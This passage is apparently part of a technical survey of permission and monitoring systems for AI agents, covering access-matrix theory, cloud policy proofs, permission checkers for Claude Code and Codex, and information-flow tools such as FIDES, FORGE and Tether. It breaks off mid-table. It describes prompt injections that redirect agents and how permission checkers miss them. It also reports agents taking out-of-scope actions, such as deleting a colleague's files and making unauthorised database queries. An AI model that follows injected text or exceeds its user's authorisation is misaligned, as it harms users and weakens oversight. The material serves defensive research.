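| Sam | | *own* |
| Joe | | *read* |
| Ann | *indirect* | *read*, during an indirect read |

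Ann can now read Data, although Sam gave her no rights and every command passed its own check. In the attack on Anthropic's GitHub action, the right to edit issues similarly led, through another agent, to the right to change code.

Harrison and colleagues call a matrix *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. Even a temporary addition makes the matrix unsafe, because a program could copy the file before the right is removed. Sam can always give *read* away, so they suggest removing trusted subjects like Sam before checking whether the matrix is safe. Even without Sam, this matrix is unsafe for *read*, because Ann can get it through Joe.

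### Why no method works for every system

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed rules. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can simulate any Turing machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and *own* links each subject to the next. A subject's right over itself stands for the symbol in that cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands carry out the machine's rules by replacing these rights, and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A method that could decide safety for every matrix could therefore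 decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no method can do.

Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* states that the problem remains undecidable even when no command can remove anything. Real computers can hold only a limited number of objects, so the problem is decidable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete even when no command can create anything, which probably means the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

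### Systems simple enough to check

Harrison and colleagues did find an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Such a command cannot both create an object and assign rights over it, so creating many objects doesn't help a right to spread. They calculated that if a leak is possible, it needs at most

*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks the right, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, |*S*| the number of subjects at the start and |*O*| the number of objects. For a system the size of Sam's, with three rights, three subjects and four objects, that is 61 commands. An algorithm can try every sequence up to that length.

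In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected the analysis's false assumption that removing rights could never matter. Their version is the one to use for an exact bound. The one-change restriction is also unrealistic, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledged. Even Sam's Create command makes two changes, adding a file and assigning its ownership.

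A more useful example is the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented in 1976. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, safety in their model can be decided in time proportional to the size of the system. A subject with the *take* right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject with *grant* over another can give the other its own rights. If Ann had *take* over Joe, she could acquire Joe's right to read Data. These rules are the same in every take-grant system, so an algorithm can follow chains of *take* and *grant* to find out whether a right can spread. The general problem that Harrison and colleagues studied is unsolvable because their model let designers invent any commands they liked.

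### Predicting what a program will do

An agent with a shell can run any program, so predicting its effects takes much more than an access matrix. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

The same reasoning applies to effects such as deleting a file. A programmer can wrap any program that doesn't touch the file in a second program that runs the first and then deletes the file. To predict whether the second program will delete the file, a checker would have to determine whether the first ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

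Neither result prevents someone from proving that a particular program or permission system is safe. A checker can also answer "safe" only when it has a proof and refuse everything else, though it will then block some harmless programs. Harrison and colleagues compare this to a test that programming language designers use to show that a grammar is unambiguous. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous, but the grammars of most programming languages pass. Harrison and colleagues looked for a similarly useful test for permission systems and did not find one. Neither result rules out stopping an effect while the program runs.

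For agents, missing information is often a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The workflow that deployed the price fix was short and easy to predict, but Claude Code's permission checker didn't receive it.

### Proving what a cloud policy allows

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can answer some of these questions because its permission language is deliberately limited. A customer's policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each statement specifies the requesters, actions and resources it covers, sometimes with further conditions. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

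Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates a policy into a logical formula:

(*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

Each *A* describes the requests that one statement allows, and each *D* describes the requests that one statement denies. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Zelkova uses one to look for a request that the policy grants but shouldn't. If the solver shows that no such request exists, this proves the policy safe in that respect. AWS contrasts this with its policy simulator, which tests one request at a time.

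In one example, a university stores an exam and its answers in a folder. One policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Another lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy grants everything the first does. The second policy also grants much more, since it lets any stranger read the answers.

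Small differences in wording can also change what a policy allows. Backes and colleagues show two nearly identical policies for a message queue that both appear to accept messages from only one source. One uses a condition that also holds when a request gives no source, so anyone can send a message. Zelkova marks only that policy as public, because it analyzes which requests a policy grants, not how the policy is written.

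This kind of problem is also PSPACE-complete, but real policies are usually much easier than the worst case. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle. The policy language has no loops, and a policy's decision depends only on the details of the request, so Zelkova avoids the difficulties of predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

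People still have to decide what counts as public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS defines it as access beyond a limited set of trusted accounts, networks and users. That definition is awkward to apply to network addresses, because a policy that trusts one company's network may cover thousands of addresses.

Zelkova determines who may take an action but doesn't predict the action's effects. For example, it can prove that strangers cannot write to a folder, but it can't tell what another program will do with a file that a permitted user puts there. Examining a single policy may also not be enough to see how rights combine. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* points out that preventing people from using their existing rights to gain greater ones often requires analysing relationships between several services.

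### Dry runs and deployment previews

A shell command is harder to analyse than a cloud policy because it can run a script the agent has just written or act on a reply from a remote server.

Some programs can do a *dry run*, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out. A permission system can use this report instead of analysing the command from outside. A list of 40 files that would be deleted, for example, is much easier to judge than the pattern that selects them. Git can list what a push would send. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, compares the configuration a team wants with the current one and shows what it would create, change or destroy.

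A dry run reports only what the program's developers built it to report, and most scripts don't offer one. It can't show details that don't exist yet, such as the address a cloud provider will assign to a new server. The situation can also change between the preview and the real run. Terraform partly addresses this by letting a team save a plan and apply only that plan, and it rejects the plan if its own record of the system has changed since. A preview may itself have effects, since it can contact a server and reveal information.

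Dry runs also usually leave out what other programs do in response. A dry run of the price fix's push would have listed the changed code but not the deployment that followed. To predict the deployment, the permission system would have needed a preview from GitHub as well.

AWS can preview a change to permissions and show whether it would make a storage folder accessible to the public or to other accounts. This works well because AWS enforces the same policy that it analyses.

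### Declared effects

People can write down a tool's effects when they can't calculate them. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives each tool an effect class, such as reading, communication, financial or deletion. It also marks the inputs that determine whom or what the tool affects, such as the recipient of a payment.

Before the agent starts, ToolFence uses a separate model to turn the user's request into a list of permissions. This model's only input is the request and the reviewed tool descriptions, so text from a web page can't influence it. If the user asks for a payment of $100 to BillPay, the list permits one financial action with that recipient and amount. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. If a prompt injection changes the recipient, the tool and effect class stay the same, but the check rejects the call. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, another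 model can approve an addition.

Li and colleagues tested how much each part of ToolFence contributes, using the model Llama 3.3 70B and a set of attacks through tool results and stored memories. Without a defence, 45.4% of the attacks succeeded. With ToolFence, 5.1% did. When they removed the checks on inputs but kept those on tools and effect classes, the rate rose to 24%. An effect class such as "financial action" is evidently too broad to serve as a permission by itself, because it covers both paying a landlord and paying a thief.

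ToolFence was much weaker against attacks spread over many steps. With the model Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence. Attackers could make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

### Who vouches for the declarations

A tool's developer knows it best but may describe it carelessly or dishonestly. ToolFence therefore keeps two descriptions of each tool. The agent sees a catalogue that may include the developer's text, while the permission check uses a separate, reviewed list that the developer's text can't change. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex relies more on the developer's annotations, although users can also configure which calls need approval.

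A reviewed list is safer, but its reviewers can still be wrong. They might reasonably have classed Claude Code's web-fetching tool as reading and missed that its requests to Hugging Face add to a published count. They also have to repeat the review when a tool changes. A shell can produce almost any effect, so its class would either be too broad to be useful or depend on the command.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, address the problem of different tools with the same effect. They define two actions *a* and *a′* as equivalent if their effects are the same:

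*a* ≡ₑ *a′* if and only if Effects(*a*) = Effects(*a′*)

An email, a web request and a shell command may all send the same file to the same outsider, so a rule against that disclosure has to cover all three. Defining Effects(*a*) by what an action does, whichever tool it uses, is therefore right for effect-based control, but the definition doesn't provide a way to calculate those effects. By the reasoning behind Rice's theorem, no algorithm can calculate them for every program.

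CONTINUITY requires the people who deploy it to list the effects they want to protect against and make every route to those effects pass through a checkpoint. The checkpoint requires a permit for the exact action, supported by signed records that trace it back to the original authorisation. Zheng and Yang prove that if even one route to an effect bypasses the checkpoint, the guarantee for that effect fails.

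In Zheng and Yang's tests, CONTINUITY stopped all 2,560 simulated attacks, while a simpler combination of controls let 65.6% through. The attacks came from 32 kinds of fault that Zheng and Yang had listed themselves, and the tests did not use a language model. The result shows that CONTINUITY handles the routes and faults its designers thought of. They acknowledge that it cannot find every equivalent route and will enforce a false statement if a trusted service signs one.

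### What permission checkers see and how often they err

A permission checker estimates an action's effects when nobody has calculated or declared them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes instructions for the checker to judge an action's real-world impact as well as its wording. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker should consider what the script does. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user's messages cover it.

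Anthropic withholds tool results from the checker because they could carry a prompt injection, and withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something. Including both also made the checker worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user authorised.

OpenAI's checker, Auto-review, receives more information. It is a second Codex agent that sees the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It reviews only requests that need approval, such as requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without review, and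 Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.

Both companies have published error rates:

| Checker | Test | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
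| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Missed 0.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands also shown to 1,053 human testers | Missed 11% |

The tests differ too much to compare the two products. The 52 real overeager actions are the most realistic test of dangerous actions, but a small one. OpenAI's miss rate for prompt injections rises to 9.8% when the test includes deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses minor. In the August test, the checker did far better than the human testers, most of whom approved the dangerous command.

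A checker can catch more harmful actions when it has more information about their surroundings. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's checker with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the checker facts such as whether a push would go to a public or private repository and which uncommitted work a command might discard. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved checker caught about half of the ones it had previously missed.

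In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request, and the checker might treat that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Even a perfect prediction of the effect wouldn't prevent this error, because the checker must also determine what the user meant to allow.

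### Stating what the user authorised

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by running Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting someone else's and the permission checker approved it.

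Yang and colleagues recorded the agents' actions and sent them to the checkers again without carrying them out. This time, they added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for instance that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named user and component. The actions stayed the same, but many of the decisions changed:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
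| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models did not produce a similar improvement. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's checker went from 10 misses in 24 to one with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and intent, but their tests didn't measure unstated limits separately. In Yang's study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results, so a stronger model had no more information about those rules than a weaker one.

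Calling all the original approvals errors is harsh, because the benchmark leaves the scope unclear on purpose. The added sentences came from its answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas a real user might forget a restriction or get one wrong. Still, eight such sentences covered all the types of task and environment, which suggests that a team could write many of its limits once as standing rules.

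Even when the scope is stated, a checker must still identify what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common checking procedure that could run on different models. With the scope stated but tool results hidden, it approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when it could see the results. Hiding tool results, as Anthropic does to protect against prompt injection, can therefore cause a checker to miss out-of-scope actions. A reasonable compromise would be to look up the job's owner with ordinary code and give the checker only that fact, much as Anthropic now does with a repository's visibility.

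A checker can also rate an action as poorly authorised and approve it anyway. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. An action can be both and still be outside what the user allowed, as deleting a colleague's file may be.

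The added sentences helped the agents even more than the checkers. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each agent, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, none of the out-of-scope actions in the study came from an attacker. An agent that follows a prompt injection may ignore the limits its user stated, and the checker would then have to enforce them.

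## Rules based on where data came from and what has already happened

A permission checker has to judge an action before it happens, often without the facts it needs. Many of those facts concern what the agent has already done, so software can record them instead of predicting them. For example, uploading a file to a website may be harmless at first but leak data later if the agent has since copied a customer list into the file. The command is the same both times, so a permission system needs a record of the copying to distinguish the two uploads.

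### Data labels and how they combine

Information-flow control keeps such a record by giving every piece of data a *data label*, which marks how far to trust it and who may read it. As an agent uses the data, software carries the labels along and checks them before allowing an effect. Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

A *lattice* is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive, with operations for combining them. Tracking data requires only one of these operations, the *join*, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A simple lattice for trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and joining them gives untrusted. So a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted.

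For confidentiality, a label can list the permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read a sales forecast, and B, C and D may read a legal memo. If an agent combines the two in a report, A must not see it because of the memo, and D must not see it because of the forecast. The join keeps only the readers that both lists share:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Adding documents can never loosen the restrictions, so the list of permitted readers can never grow. If the agent added a page that only C and D may read, C would be the only permitted reader left.

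### Two rules for agents

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these labels to agents through two basic rules:

1. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the choice of action and all its inputs are trusted.
2. An agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

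Under the second rule, the agent could email the report to B but not to A. A prompt injection could still choose the agent's actions, but the rule limits who can learn anything from them. Under the first rule alone, the agent could send the report to A if the user asked. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional because no untrusted text influenced it. An agent can follow both rules and still do damage by mistake, as it can under Meta's Agents Rule of Two.

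Data labels allow finer decisions than Meta's rule, because the same agent can send one document and not another.

### What a model writes after reading untrusted text

In an ordinary program, the instructions show how each output depends on the inputs, so software can pass a label from one variable to the next. Labels can't be tracked this way through a language model, because any part of the conversation may have influenced any word of its reply. The cautious solution is to give the reply the join of every label in the conversation. One untrusted email then makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, and the first rule blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run.

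Costa and colleagues measured how much these rules reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks without rules and 20% with them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to recover some of those tasks. It hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the three newest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails, receives a variable name, and asks the Slack tool to send the variable's contents. Any instructions hidden in the emails reach the colleague but not the model.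 FIDES can then use a looser version of the first rule, in which the choice of tool and the recipient must be trusted but the message need not be.

If the user wants a summary, the planning model passes the variable to a second model that has no tools, and the summary goes into another variable. Hostile text could still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the second model to leave it blank, but couldn't change who receives it.

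Some tasks depend on the content of the text. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether the email contains such a request. FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. An attacker might still force the wrong answer, but a single bit can carry almost nothing in the way of new instructions. FIDES includes the type of answer in the data label, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email and still reject free text.

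The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the rules, FIDES's average task completion rate was 8 points higher than the ordinary agent's. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, so FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where many of the tools may run on untrusted data anyway. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the average lead grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and a current one would probably confuse fewer variables. But some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which no model can do without breaking the first rule.

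The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without rules. With rules, neither design let any attack through, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged, that the rules permitted, or that changed only the text of an answer. They had labeled every type of data that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, so the test doesn't show how well a team would label data without knowing the attacks. The test also left out the yes-or-no answers.

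CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from data more strictly. A model writes the whole plan as a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and uses those origins to check each tool call. Text that arrives during the run can fill in the plan's values but can't add steps. This works better for making a payment than for debugging, where each test result determines what to try next.

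CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of the remaining features, such as exceptions that redirect the program, make a plan hard to analyse in advance and weaken guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Tracing influence through a model

FIDES assumes that everything in a conversation influences everything after it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to find out what actually did. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the record of a finished run and looks for three kinds of influence:

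| Influence | Example | How NeuroTaint looks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On content | The agent rewords text from a web page and puts it in a report | Compares the wording and meaning of the two texts |
| On a decision | A search result leads the agent to call a different tool, without any of its text appearing in the call | Asks whether the agent would have made the call if the result had been neutral |
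| Through memory | The agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report days later | Stores the label with the saved data and restores it later |

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the real flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. On a 0-to-1 score that combines these two rates, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.52 for a system modelled on FIDES.

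That comparison gives credit for identifying the source responsible for an action, which FIDES doesn't attempt. In the search-result example, the comparison counted a miss for the FIDES-style system, but under the cautious labelling that Costa and colleagues describe, an agent that had read the result could not have made a consequential call at all. NeuroTaint also works only after the run, so it can help an investigator but can't prevent the effect. Its findings are estimates, while a permission rule that relies on labels requires every label to be correct.

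### Rules about earlier events

Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on facts that data labels don't record, such as whether the tests have passed, a supervisor has agreed, or the agent has already sent the message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that handles such conditions. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. It links a model's reply to everything in the conversation that the model received.

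Teams write the rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One rule blocks an action *a* that sends data outside the organisation if *a* depends on both untrusted text and a secret:

Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

Further rules define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or through other events. The definition for secrets has the same form. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a prompt injection, opens an internal file, and tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the document and the file. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, this rule would have allowed the email.

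FORGE pauses a call until the record includes everything the call may depend on. It adds facts about the call and the verified identity behind it, then applies the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if the rules produce neither. The calculation always finishes because it covers a finite list of past events, so FORGE avoids the impossibility results about predicting what a program will do. The median decision took less than a millisecond in one set of tests. FORGE also returns the reason for a denial so the agent can correct the problem and try again.

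FORGE blocks every action that the rules deny, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are accurate. This guarantee doesn't cover a program that contacts the network in a way FORGE doesn't intercept.

Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared the rules from FIDES with their own inside FORGE. Their rules check whether the user asked for an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so they can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. In every configuration shown here, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

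| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model preselects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its own rules | 62.5% | 0.2% |

This comparison of rules did not test the complete FIDES design. It suggests that checking where an action's target came from lets agents complete many more tasks than banning every consequential action after the agent reads untrusted text, with about the same protection. But even the better rules reduced task completion by 21 points. The attacks that still succeeded affected the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check.

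Rules about order worked well in a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the FDA's database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials when they were only instructed to follow this rule, and none when FORGE enforced it. With FORGE, the system still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. In another deployment, FORGE let a coding agent push code only after security scans had covered every recent edit.

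### How a wider permission can block legitimate work

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) study what happens when a team changes permissions that an agent can use only a limited number of times. Their system, also called Agenra, is a policy language with a monitor. For each value, the monitor records its data label, the call that produced it, and the earlier values that went into it. It also records the order of calls, the addresses the agent has looked up, and how often the agent has used each permission.

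In Agenra's main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice. The rules require that the text come from a tool that removes the private fields, that the address come from a designated directory, and that the agent make only one attempt. Agenra first checks that the call is properly declared and that both the user's and the application's permissions still cover it. It then applies the rules on data labels, input origins and earlier events. If all of them allow the call, Agenra deducts one use and runs the tool. A failed attempt still counts, because a message may have gone out even if the tool reported an error.

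Limited permissions can interact in surprising ways. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete B once and another to delete A once, and Agenra searches them in that order. A developer then widens the first to cover either A or B.

| Sequence | Original permissions | Widened permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | Blocked at B |
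| Delete A twice | Blocked at the second deletion | Allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, because Agenra takes the first one that fits. No permission is left for B, so a legitimate sequence fails. The second permission still covers A, so the agent can delete A again, which the original permissions prevented. A developer who tested only the first sequence would notice neither problem.

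Choosing permissions more cleverly would not always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. If the agent starts with A, the monitor must use up one of the permissions before the next action, B or C, arrives. Shivakumar and colleagues confirmed this known result in Lean.

They define a change as preserving existing work if the new permissions *P′* allow every sequence of calls that the old permissions *P* allowed:

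Allowed(*P*) ⊆ Allowed(*P′*)

Lean proves that some changes always meet this condition, including raising a limit and adding a permission at the end of the list. For other changes to limited permissions, Lean checks a proposed argument that each step under the old permissions has a matching step under the new ones. In a test with 51 changes, all 21 that preserved existing work passed the checks, and none of the other 30 did. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote those changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real changes would pass. They also checked one real change, the app builder Dyad raising its free-message limit from five to ten, and it passed.

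A rule change can keep every previously allowed sequence and still be unsafe. In the report example, allowing two sends keeps the old sequences but also lets the agent send the report twice. Agenra can look for forbidden results by trying every sequence up to a chosen length, but this soon becomes slow. Searching the report task to six steps took less than a second, while searching to eight took more than two and a half minutes.

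The Lean proofs cover the part of the monitor that makes decisions, but not the Python code that translates policies and runs tools. They show, for example, that under suitable rules, data from a confidential source can reach an outside recipient only through a tool trusted to remove the confidential parts. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that the recorded sources are complete.

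Agenra's clearest benefit is in checking changes to permissions. Tests with live agents, which used earlier versions of the policies, provide weaker evidence of its value. Attacks led an unprotected Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

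### Watching the operating system

FORGE and Agenra monitor an agent's tool calls. A script may do much more than the call that started it reveals, so two other systems monitor what programs do through the operating system.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One rule blocks any commit, including one made inside a script, unless the tests have passed. In the paper's evaluation, ActPlane resolved two to three times as many rule violations as the alternatives and slowed agents by 1.9%. But the rule still identifies commits by action labels (the Git program's name and arguments), so a commit made by a different program would not trigger it.

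*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of observation with data labels. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and uploads the file again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying gave the file the inventory's label. Tether judges a command by what it does, running it in isolation and applying its effects only if the rules allow them.

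Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of harmless runs in tests on two coding-agent benchmarks. An open-source version of Claude Code's permission checker blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. The tests left out background programs and databases, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. They also left out attacks that depend on a file's meaning, such as a harmful change to code that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues classified 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other as attacks of this kind. They also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar work.

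### Where the labels and rules come from

A monitor can apply a label perfectly and still allow a leak if the label is wrong. Agenra accepts the directory's address for Alice even if someone has tampered with the directory. It also marks the field-removing tool's output as public even if private data remains. The monitor doesn't check effects that a tool's declaration omits. Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a batch tool that performed an undeclared deletion.

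Rules can be incomplete too. The report policy, which specialists wrote for a single task, is only about 30 lines long but had two gaps. The first version let any public text go to Alice, because the rules checked the text's label but not which tool had produced it. The repaired version requires text from the field-removing tool but doesn't check that the tool's input was the report, so an attacker's text could pass through the tool and use up the only permitted send. A further rule fixes this.

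Real policies are longer. Tether's has 24 rules, plus lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to draft and revise it. For comparison, they note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. They also used Lean to prove seven general properties of the policy, such as that secret data never leaves the local network. Such proofs catch contradictions between the rules and the stated goals, but not a missing goal.

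Existing instructions to agents could supply some of the rules. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Of these, 16% depended on more than one event, and 81% of the projects had at least one such statement. But 74% of the rules that software could check left out a necessary detail, such as which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore has the agent fill in the details and write the rule. The agent can't weaken rules that someone loaded before it started, but it may write a poor rule, especially if a prompt injection influences it. FORGE can use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may omit or distort a condition.

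### Restrictions that build up

Joining labels never makes them less restrictive, so an agent tends to lose permissions as it works. A search through every file on a computer may open a secret file without showing the agent anything from it. Tether detects only that the program opened the file, so it treats the agent as having read the secret and blocks later actions. Tether blocked 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of such reads. Agents that work for many hours are more likely to have this problem because they open more files.

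One remedy is a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, described by Costa and colleagues, that estimates which messages affected a model's reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label because the model generates it without the other messages.

Most systems also need exceptions. *Declassification* lets more people read data, as when the tool removes private fields from Alice's report. *Endorsement* marks untrusted data as trusted, as when a rule accepts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email. Every exception replaces the label's guarantee with someone's judgement that the exception is harmless. Repetition can also make that judgement wrong, because enough yes-or-no answers about a secret can together reveal all of it, so the exception needs a limit for the entire run.

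## Holding effects back until they are checked

A rule about data can stop an effect only if the software applies the rule before the effect happens. This is hard with shell commands, because nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. *Staging* avoids the need for prediction. The software runs the command but keeps its changes separate from the real system, records them, checks them against the rule, and then applies or discards them. *GoEX* (2024) proposed a similar approach early on, in which users could verify an agent's actions after they ran and roll back the unwanted ones.

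Some effects suit this treatment better than others. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect *reversible* if the agent's software, holding a recent snapshot of the changed object, can restore it without outside help, and *irreversible* if it can't. Sending an email is always irreversible, but whether a deletion is reversible depends partly on who controls the object. Deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control is irreversible, even if the software could restore the same file in a local folder.

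### One command in FLOWSH

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA described FLOWSH, which applies staging to an agent's shell. Like FIDES, it labels data to show whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

In Kim and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to find related research on the web and compare it with a private project. Suppose the agent has searched the web and downloaded a paper, and now runs a script that compares the paper with the project's confidential design document and looks something up on an outside website.

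| What the script does | What FLOWSH does | The command's label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
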